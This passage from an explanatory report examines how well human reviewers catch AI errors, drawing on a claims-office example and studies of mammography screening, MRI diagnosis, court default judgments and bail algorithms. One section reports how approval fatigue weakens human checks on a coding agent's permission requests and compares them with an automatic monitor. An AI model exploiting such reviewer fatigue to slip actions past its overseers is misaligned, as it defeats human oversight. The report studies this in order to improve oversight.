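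Even flawless reviewers could not reduce the number of wrong decisions below 15, because those claims never reach them. Suppose the office also reviews a random sample of 30 unflagged claims each day, which takes 300 minutes. Over 20 working days, the sample would contain about 14 errors, and reviewers would notice 11 of them. Catching these would help few of that month's patients, but it may be enough to show that most of the errors involve scanned letters. The reviewers would also wrongly overturn about 12 correct recommendations in the sample, so a colleague should check their overrides before anyone blames the system.

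### When review makes decisions worse

Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors, and a short formula gives the point at which the new errors outnumber the corrected ones. Let e be the error rate among the claims under review, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. The average reviewed claim yields e × d corrections and (1 − e) × f new errors. Review therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

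e × d > (1 − e) × f

or, put differently, only if e is greater than f ÷ (d + f). With a detection rate of 80% and a false override rate of 2%, the error rate must exceed 2.4%. With a detection rate of 40%, it must exceed 4.8%, which is why the quick review of all claims achieved almost nothing at 5%.

Now suppose a new version of the system errs in only 1% of claims. Without review, 10 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong. If reviewers check every claim thoroughly, they correct eight of the ten errors but overturn about 20 of the 990 correct recommendations, leaving about 22 wrong decisions. The reviewers are as accurate as before, but review now does more harm than good because the system makes fewer errors for them to correct. A manager who never measures false overrides would have no reason to suspect this.

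Review can still help here if routing selects a small enough group. If 100 flagged claims contain seven of the ten errors, reviewers correct 5.6 errors and wrongly overturn 1.9 correct decisions, which reduces the number of wrong decisions from ten to 6.3. With so few errors to find, avoiding false overrides also matters more than catching every error. In the thorough review of every claim, raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would prevent two wrong decisions, while halving the false override rate would prevent ten.

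### Unequal harms and the price of a review

So far every mistake has counted the same, which is plainly wrong for medical claims. Refusing necessary physiotherapy can do lasting damage, whereas paying for six sessions that the policy does not cover costs the insurer some money. To allow for this, the formula needs the harm of each kind of mistake and the cost of a review:

e × d × H₁ > (1 − e) × f × H₂ + c

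Here H₁ is the harm of an AI error, H₂ is the harm of a false override, and c is what one review costs.

In a batch of 1,000 recommended refusals of which ten are wrong, thorough review prevents eight wrongful refusals and causes about 20 wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal does more than two and a half times the harm of a wrongful payment, review reduces the total harm even though it more than doubles the number of wrong decisions. If the harm is €1,000 for a wrongful refusal and €200 for a wrongful payment, review prevents €8,000 of harm and causes €3,960, a net gain of €4,040. But it also takes 10,000 minutes of staff time, which at €45 an hour costs €7,500, more than the gain. Review is worth its cost only if a wrongful refusal does more than about €1,430 of harm. The result therefore depends heavily on the insurer's estimate of that harm, which the insurer has an interest in setting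 low because it pays the reviewers while the patient bears most of the harm.

When one kind of error does more harm than the other, recommended refusals and recommended payments need different confidence thresholds for sending claims to a person. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, and detection and false override rates are the same as before, thorough review of a recommended refusal is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 0.5%, ignoring staff time. For a recommended payment, the chance must exceed 11%, because a reviewer who mistakenly overrides it causes a wrongful refusal.

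Health economists have made calculations of this kind for breast screening, where the case decision is whether to call a woman back for further tests. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models the UK programme, in which two people read each mammogram. Keeping both readers and adding AI produced the largest health gain, 0.00023 quality-adjusted life years per woman, or about two hours of life in full health, but cost an extra £72.79 per woman. At £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year, those two hours are worth £4.60. Replacing both readers with AI produced a smaller health gain but saved £160 per woman, which made it the best option overall. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* shows that the harm of false alarms can matter too. In its model, AI alone missed the fewest cancers but raised 4,097 false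 alarms and added 1.35 million Singapore dollars to total costs. AI that assisted human readers had the best economic profile. Because the two models favour different arrangements, an office should be cautious about applying results from elsewhere to its own cases.

### A field trial in breast screening

The best field evidence on AI routing comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national screening programme. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and the trial tested whether AI could pick out those that need both. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from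 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read those with lower scores. Only 7.2% scored 10. When the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram.

The radiologists could also see the system's score while they read, and for scores of 8 and above they could switch on marks over suspicious areas after finishing their own reading. According to Hernström and colleagues, the researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists to raise fewer false alarms at low scores and miss fewer cancers at high ones. For roughly the top 1% of scores, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they evidently felt free to disagree with the system.

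The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. This count does not show how much time the radiologists saved. They found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

Finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed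 to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, based on 82 cancers against 93. This overstates the result, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

Screening caught 80.5% of all known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Among women without cancer, 98.5% in each group got a correct all-clear. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that a later screening would have found, but some may never have needed treatment. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured such overdiagnosis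 or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from routing and how much from the scores and marks. Kristina Lång, who led it, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is now running the same AI on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists performed on similar cases with and without its help. Other trials used AI differently, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against using a pooled result. In one trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the new pair found about as many cancers as before. In a Korean trial, AI assisted a single reader, and detection rose by 13.8%.

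Radiologists read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test routing that would keep the knee claim from every reviewer. Its early figures give some idea of what would happen. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores from 1 to 7. Radiologists found six cancers among these women and recalled another 253 of them in whom they found no cancer, some because of symptoms the women had reported. If every mistake counted equally, nobody should read these mammograms. Before counting the radiologists' time, reading them makes sense if missing a cancer is more than about 42 times as bad as a needless recall, and many people would probably say that it is.

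Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a retrospective study by researchers in Norway of 30,724 examinations, in which only those with high AI scores would go on to a radiologist. This could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. However, the 2.7% covers only cancers that people had caught without such routing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* also looked at interval cancers, which screening had not caught. The version of the AI system used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5%, but the second was almost the same, at 44.5%. A reader could not have caught all of these interval cancers, since ecancer cites estimates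 that only 20–30% were detectable on the earlier mammogram. Still, an office that tests its routing only against errors its reviewers have already found will think the routing is safer than it is.

Routing can also send a case back for another check after people have cleared it. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, for women whose mammograms radiologists had judged clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an MRI scan or no scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among women who had the scan. A claims office could similarly run a separate model over refusals before posting them and give the most doubtful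 ones to another reviewer. The method still depends on a good score, because a woman whose cancer the AI rates as low risk does not get the scan.

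## Whether reviewers notice wrong recommendations, and what helps

Routing the knee claim to a reviewer helps the patient only if the reviewer notices that the refusal is wrong. In the claims office example, hurried reviewers corrected 40% of wrong recommendations and careful ones 80%. Rates measured in experiments differ at least as much. In one recent experiment, people stopped about one in seven dangerous actions, while in another, clinicians correctly diagnosed two-thirds of the cases the AI got wrong.

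### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a signal from background noise. For a reviewer, the signal is a wrong recommendation. Correcting one is a hit, confirming one is a miss, and overturning a correct recommendation is a false alarm. The detection rate is therefore the reviewer's hit rate, and the false override rate is her false alarm rate.

Two separate things determine these rates. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, and the threshold is how much evidence of a mistake she wants before she overrides. Every file leaves her with some degree of doubt. Wrong recommendations usually raise more doubt than correct ones, but the two overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses, the doubts follow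 two bell curves of the same width, and sensitivity is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate both quantities from the two rates:

sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the hurried reviewers, Z(40%) is −0.25 and Z(2%) is −2.05, which gives a sensitivity of 1.8 and a threshold of 1.15.

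Suppose the manager is unhappy with the 40% detection rate and urges everyone to be more suspicious. The reviewers have no more time or information than before, so their sensitivity stays at 1.8 and only their threshold for overriding falls. If they reach a detection rate of 80% (Z = 0.84), their false override rate will be about 17% (Z = 0.84 − 1.80 = −0.96), which means overriding some 160 of the 950 correct recommendations.

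| Reviewers | Sensitivity | Errors corrected (of 50) | Correct decisions overturned (of 950) | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 1.8 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Hurried and urged to be suspicious | 1.8 | 40 | 160 | 170 |
| Careful | 2.9 | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| Careful, with a slightly higher threshold | 2.9 | 35 | 8 | 23 |

The manager's appeal more than triples the number of wrong decisions. Giving reviewers ten minutes with each file, by contrast, raises their sensitivity to 2.9, because they see more of the evidence. They can then improve on both measures, and in the last row they correct 70% of the errors and overturn fewer than 1% of the correct recommendations.

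The model treats the reviewer's evidence as fixed, but a suspicious reviewer may open an attachment she would otherwise have skipped. If she finds the surgeon's letter, she has better evidence as well as a lower threshold for overriding. But opening attachments takes time, and the hurried reviewers have only 3.6 minutes per claim. Urging them to be suspicious without giving them more time will mostly produce overrides based on hunches.

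### How much doubt is enough

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the same theory to work out the best threshold from the reviewer's sensitivity, how common the signal is and what each kind of mistake costs. Applied to claims, the rule is that a reviewer should override when what she sees in the file is at least

(1 − e) ÷ e × H₂ ÷ H₁

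times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a correct one. As before, e is the error rate, H₁ the harm of an AI error and H₂ the harm of a false override. At an error rate of 5% and with equal harms, the ratio is 95 ÷ 5, or 19. The surgeon's letter easily passes this test, because few correctly refused claims contain a letter about an infection after the operation. A vague feeling that the bill looks odd does not.

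Hurried reviewers who followed this rule would correct only 23% of the errors, but they would overturn so few correct recommendations that 44 wrong decisions would remain instead of 49. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the ratio for recommended refusals falls to 3.8. The same reviewers should then correct 56% of wrong refusals and accept a false override rate of 5%.

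Some deference to the system is therefore reasonable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) argues that people who work with an alarm should use two thresholds for deciding that a signal is present, with the lower one applying when the alarm has sounded. Flags on claims work the same way. With the figures used earlier, the 360 flagged claims require a ratio of about 9 and the other 640 a ratio of about 42, so a doubt that justifies an override in a flagged claim may be too weak in an unflagged one.

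Under this rule, the ratio rises to 99 when the error rate is 1%, and hurried reviewers who want to make the fewest mistakes would correct only about 5% of the errors. They would agree with almost every recommendation, but not out of laziness. An employer who wants them to catch more errors has to improve what they can see, or tell them that missed errors count for more than false alarms.

### Why people accept wrong recommendations

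Automation bias goes beyond this reasonable deference. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, cites a standard definition with two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not report it. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. The knee claim can easily lead to both errors. The reviewer doesn't look for a letter because the system didn't report one, and she then confirms the refusal.

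Anchoring can mislead even a reviewer who reads the letter, because people who start from a suggested answer tend to move too little away from it. If she sees the recommendation "refuse" first, she may decide that the infection was too minor to count as a medical ground, though she might have judged otherwise if she had started with the letter.

Benk and Miller measured this kind of influence with word puzzles. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants had no help. Others saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some of these groups also got explanations or tools for exploring other interpretations. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. All groups were about equally accurate overall. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme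 than people without help did, while the evidence-only group did not differ significantly from people without help. Participants who knew more about the subject were better at telling real themes from false ones, but knowledge made no difference to how much evidence they needed.

Participants in this experiment were looking for themes, not AI errors, so the results do not show how often reviewers detect AI errors. The shift was not necessarily harmful, because participants without help were very cautious and must have missed many themes, and the recommendations moved people closer to a neutral threshold. But reviewers are a weaker check on advice if that advice changes how much evidence they require.

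The problem is worse when errors are rare, partly because reviewers get little practice at finding them. A hurried reviewer with 100 files a day receives about five wrong recommendations. She corrects two and seldom hears about the other three. She also overturns about two correct recommendations, thinking they are wrong. She therefore counts about four errors and has no reason to suspect that she missed more than half of the real ones.

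Limited time also makes checking harder. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answers to which the system seemed likely to give undeserved points. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based preselection of job applicants, found that how thoroughly people checked affected the quality of their decisions.

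Training in the use of AI is not enough to protect reviewers from being misled by wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had such training. Those who received error-free recommendations from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial shows how much the errors reduced accuracy but not how either group would have done without AI.

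### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Some of the largest figures on routine approval come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before actions such as changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval.

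On its own, the 97% is weak evidence of careless reviewing, since most of the commands are probably harmless. In our claims office, the hurried reviewers would approve 96% of recommendations and the careful ones 94%, even though the careful reviewers catch twice as many errors. A manager who looks only at the approval rate can hardly tell the two groups apart.

Measuring what people miss requires cases with a known answer. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the firm was evaluating them but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused permission. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

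Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a mistake would not have affected their own files. The comparison omits false alarm rates. A check that blocked every command would score 100%, so nobody can calculate the sensitivity of either the testers or the software from these numbers. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these limitations, and it is what one would expect when a person answers the same question dozens of times and the answer is nearly always yes.

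The contrast with plans suggests asking people less often and about larger matters. This is only weak evidence, because users may reject a plan over taste, whereas a single command usually carries out something they already requested.

### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in the claims office.

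People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people chose between set options, as a claims reviewer does, this loss was 0.27. In tasks such as writing a text, there was instead a gain of 0.19, which was not statistically significant.

When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.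 Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer, though they could not confirm this with their data.

If that pattern held everywhere, every improvement in the AI would weaken the case for review. But it may not hold everywhere, because results varied greatly between experiments, most of the systems were older than today's language models, and laboratory tasks may not resemble office work. Average accuracy also doesn't reflect the advantage of a reviewer who can open a letter that the system failed to read. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but the uncertainty was too large to draw a conclusion.

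A study of knee injuries shows both the benefit and the harm of AI advice. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to examine 200 MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Every clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without. The rounds were 14 days apart, so in principle the clinicians read each scan afresh the second time. This design is useful partly because each reading made with the AI can be compared with the same clinician's reading of that scan without it.

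With AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the time per scan fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. The published figures imply that the AI alone was right on about 91% of the scans, which makes it more accurate than the average clinician working alone but less accurate than the average clinician using AI. The averages differ considerably between the scans that the AI got right and those it got wrong.

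| Share of correct diagnoses | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians with AI | 99% | 67% |

In 833 of the 8,000 readings, a correct AI diagnosis led clinicians to correct a mistake they had made alone. In 132, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was wrong. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency between the rounds, but probably not many, because clinicians abandoned 24% of their originally correct diagnoses where the AI was wrong, compared with 0.4% where it was right. The 132 cases made up 45.5% of all the mistakes clinicians made with AI.

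The AI misled specialists in sports medicine 1.6 times each on average, and orthopaedic doctors without that training 4.5 times. The doctors without the training also improved most, from 79.0% to 95.5%. Before the test, Wang and colleagues had warned everyone not to rely on the AI when it reported low confidence, and the screen showed its confidence in colour. Many of the misleading cases still occurred at low confidence. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that the AI had misled them.

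The test covered a single diagnosis, with no patient present, and two of the researchers worked for a company that develops medical AI. Even so, a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would see a large improvement and miss the ten-point drop on the scans where it most needed its doctors' judgment.

### Four minutes for a debt case

A 2026 experiment more closely resembles work in a claims office, because its participants had to search case files for facts. It concerns default judgments, in which a court rules for the party that brought the case because the defendant has not responded. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond. When they don't, the court's staff are the main protection against unjustified claims, which can lead to deductions from defendants' wages.

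Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that the court's staff receive up to 30,000 requests a year to review. From the number of cases and staff hours, they estimate that the court's research attorneys spend four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. An average file has about 55 pages, which leaves a little over four seconds per page.

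The researchers drew up detailed instructions with lawyers and judges from the court and audited 188 cases in which companies that buy up old debts had won default judgments. Of these, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt that was too old to claim or a missing key document. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount because it was inconsistent with the original claim, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. Ninety-two of the cases came from a sample of requests chosen regardless of outcome. The court had granted all 92, including six with major defects.

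Three law students independently assessed each case in the audit, taking 14.1 minutes on average, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. The court's standard is about four minutes per case. At 30,000 cases a year, review would take about 7,000 hours at the students' pace, compared with 2,000 at the court's.

The researchers then built a "Default Assistant" to speed up the search. For each requirement, it finds relevant pages and has a language model pick out quotations and tables. The software discards any it cannot find in the file. The language model uses the rest to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation. The user can click a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page.

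To test it, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. The two groups worked in separate rooms and used the same checklist of seven main requirements. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Each group produced 204 case reviews.

Students with the assistant were right about each requirement roughly 94% of the time on average, compared with roughly 88% without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent an average of 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. Accuracy improved most where they had to search many pages for a fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors about the debt's balance at the time the original lender wrote it off. The assistant made almost no difference to accuracy when they had to compare the amount in the request with the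 amount in the original complaint, which takes little searching.

Here the signal is a defective request. Students without AI correctly objected to 86% of the 44 least serious defects and wrongly objected to 31% of the requests that were in order. With AI, these rates were 89% and 18%. Sensitivity, the students' ability to tell defective requests from sound ones, rose from about 1.6 to 2.1, whereas recommendations in the word-puzzle experiment had only moved the threshold. The citations may well explain this difference, but the experiment cannot prove it because no group received recommendations or citations alone.

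Some over-reliance remained. For every kind of requirement where the assistant made mistakes, Worledge and colleagues compared students who used it with students who judged the same cases without it. The assisted students tended to do worse. They still caught most of the mistakes, and the gains from following correct recommendations were larger than these losses.

Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, one percentage point less than the students who used it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that AI helps people review files than that people improve on the AI.

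The study has other limits. The students were new to this work, while court staff may have handled hundreds of such cases. The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist that the court does not normally use, and those without the assistant were much more willing to reject requests than the court had been. With less time per case, the assistant might improve accuracy more but save less time. Only 11 requests had defects serious enough that the court should have rejected them outright. The unassisted students caught eight of these and the assisted students nine. A single session also cannot show whether people check the citations less carefully after several months. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court to find out.

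### Remedies and what they cost

Advice on preventing automation bias is more common than tests of that advice. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an overview of existing reviews, found that the reviews mostly present remedies as recommendations or design principles without assessing how well those remedies work. The evidence for the measures below is uneven, and some of it is indirect.

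**Deciding before seeing the recommendation.** A reviewer who reads the file first cannot anchor on the system's answer. The nearest test is Benk and Miller's group that saw evidence but no recommendation, which kept roughly the same standard of evidence as people without AI. It was also the slowest group, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got a bare recommendation. If claims took longer in the same proportion, each would take six minutes instead of 3.6, and the ten reviewers could check only 600 claims a day.

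Never showing the recommendation would also lose its benefits, including the 833 corrected diagnoses in the knee study. It is better to show it after the reviewer has recorded her own decision, and to re-examine the case if the two disagree. In the knee study, the AI and the clinician working alone were both wrong in only about 2% of readings. Resolving every disagreement correctly could therefore have reduced the error rate to that level, from 3.6% with ordinary AI assistance. In practice, some disagreements would be resolved wrongly, and re-examining them would add a lot of work, since the clinician and the AI would have disagreed in at least 18% of readings.

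Another option is to hide only the recommendations most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues calculated that withholding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans would have reduced the misleading cases from 132 to 77 and the helpful corrections only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would have fallen by 8.6%. They did not test this with clinicians, and they chose the scans using results from the same test, so the real benefit is probably smaller. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation study, found that hiding poor predictions helps when the person is more accurate than the AI, but showing everything is better when the AI is more accurate.

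**Explanations.** Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised study in which doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states became less accurate when they used systematically biased AI models. Pictures meant to explain the AI's reasoning did not help. In the word puzzles, the group given explanations with its recommendations moved furthest from the unassisted threshold.

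The knee claim suggests why. "The policy covers twelve sessions, and this bill is for sessions thirteen to eighteen" is a clear, true and persuasive explanation of the refusal, but it gives the reviewer no hint that a letter is missing. Explanations are easy to produce, but reading them takes time that she could spend on the file.

**Citations that can be checked.** A citation helps when checking an answer is much quicker than finding it, as it was for dates and balances in the debt files. Citations are the only remedy here with good experimental evidence of both better accuracy and time savings, though it is uncertain what the citations themselves contributed. Most of the work comes before reviewers use the software. Lawyers and court staff needed several rounds to agree on the requirements, and someone has to update the software whenever the law or the court's practice changes.

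Citations don't show what evidence the system missed, though. The insurer's system could cite the session limit accurately and highlight the right line of the policy, and the refusal would still be wrong. The Default Assistant partly avoids this problem because it has to look for evidence on every requirement and flags those for which it finds too little. An insurer could similarly have its system answer a separate question about medical grounds for further sessions and list every page it could not read. A reviewer who saw "No medical grounds found; page 7 is an unreadable scan" would know to check page 7.

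Adding a second hurried reviewer raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 64% if both read every claim independently and either can overturn the recommendation. Each misses 60% of the errors, so both miss the same error 36% of the time (60% × 60%). False overrides roughly double, to 4%. If both must agree to overturn a recommendation, they catch 16% of the errors and false overrides almost disappear. A majority vote among three would catch 35%, fewer than one reviewer alone, because each reviewer misses more than half of the errors.

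These figures assume that the readers make unrelated mistakes. Two people who rely on the same recommendation and the same summary will tend to miss the same letter, so the second reader should see neither the recommendation nor the colleague's decision. In the Los Angeles audit, even trained students with written instructions disagreed on the last payment date and the age of the debt in about 12% of comparisons. A second opinion would have some value there, but it doubles the reading time. In the same 7.2 minutes, one reviewer could read the file properly, which may work better when the evidence is in an attachment that quick readers never open.

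**Planted test cases.** The office can mix claims with known errors in with the real ones, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, to measure directly what share of errors reviewers catch. Checking twenty planted claims a month, at 3.6 minutes each, would take each reviewer 72 minutes. Planting errors would also make them more common, which should keep reviewers more alert, though none of the experiments described here tested this.

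Such tests give only a rough estimate of an individual's detection rate because each reviewer sees few planted errors. If a reviewer catches 8 of her 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 19% and 64%. For the whole office, 80 out of 200 narrows the range to between about 33% and 47%, which is precise enough to compare one screen design with another. The office also needs to include claims that it knows to be correct, so that it can count false overrides and avoid rewarding reviewers who object to everything. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If every test claim has a wrong date of birth on the first page, the office will measure a high detection rate without learning whether reviewers read the letters in the file. The software must also prevent any letters about the planted errors from reaching patients.

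## When reviewers overrule the AI: discretion and accuracy

A reviewer who notices something odd in a file still has to decide whether it justifies an override. In the knee claim, an override is justified because the surgeon's letter brings the bill under an exception in the policy. But another reviewer might pay a similar bill because the patient wrote a moving letter, or refuse a bill the system would pay because she caught a fraudster that morning.

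Leaving partial payments aside, an override is right exactly when the recommendation was wrong. Overrides therefore reduce errors only if more than half of the overturned recommendations were wrong. Suppose reviewers make 50 overrides in a week. Thirty are based on a document that the system missed, and 27 of those are right. The other twenty are based on hunches. Since 5% of recommendations are wrong, only one of these twenty is right if hunches are no better than chance. The reviewers have then corrected 28 errors and made 22 new ones. With forty hunches instead of twenty, they would have corrected 29 and made 41, even though they read the documents just as well.

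### Private information and noise

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, offers a framework for this problem. An AI system predicts from recorded characteristics (X), such as a defendant's age, charges and criminal history. A judge can use X too, but she also sees facts about the case (U) that nobody entered into the data, such as an expression of remorse. Her prediction also responds to noise (ε), factors that carry little or no information, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness.

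system's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

The functions f and g describe how each turns information into a prediction, so the two can disagree even when they have the same facts. Economists call U private information. In the knee claim, the bill and the session limit belong to X. The surgeon's letter is in the same file but belongs to U because the system could not read it. The reviewer's mood after a difficult phone call belongs to ε.

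Noise can make human decisions much worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained one model to predict crime and another to predict the judges' decisions. Replacing the judges with even the second model would have reduced crime. That model copied the judges' general habits without their variation from case to case, so the variation must have made their decisions worse on balance. The judges also misused information in the data, tending to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

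### Outcomes that nobody observes

It can be hard to tell whether an override was right. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice, the court will learn whether he comes back for trial, but if she jails him, nobody will know whether he would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Lenders have the same problem, since they can't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

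Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss a court date or commit a crime. The algorithm would also have released 80, including ten whom the judge jailed. Of the 70 defendants both would release, nine miss a court date or commit a crime. The algorithm's total would be between nine, if none of the other ten did so, and 19, if all of them did. The judge's 12 falls within that range, so we cannot tell from the records which of the two chose better.

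The behaviour of released people with similar records is not a reliable guide to what jailed people would have done if released, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons that are not in the data. Judges may also have legitimate aims besides preventing crime. A sentence also serves as punishment, for instance, so a judge who departs from a risk score has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

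Decisions on insurance claims are easier to check. Whether the insurer should pay for the physiotherapy depends on the policy and the file, and a second reader can check them whether the insurer paid or refused. However, much of the field research on overrides comes from the courts, where researchers need more elaborate methods.

### Sixty-two judges and a pretrial algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. Across 37,855 cases, the 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and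 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

A lenient judge may see more misconduct simply because she releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes because the court's rota assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so the judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. For the defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate under each judge against that judge's release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. The value at that point estimates the misconduct rate if the court had released everyone in the group. Without this estimate, the share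 of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the jailed defendants.

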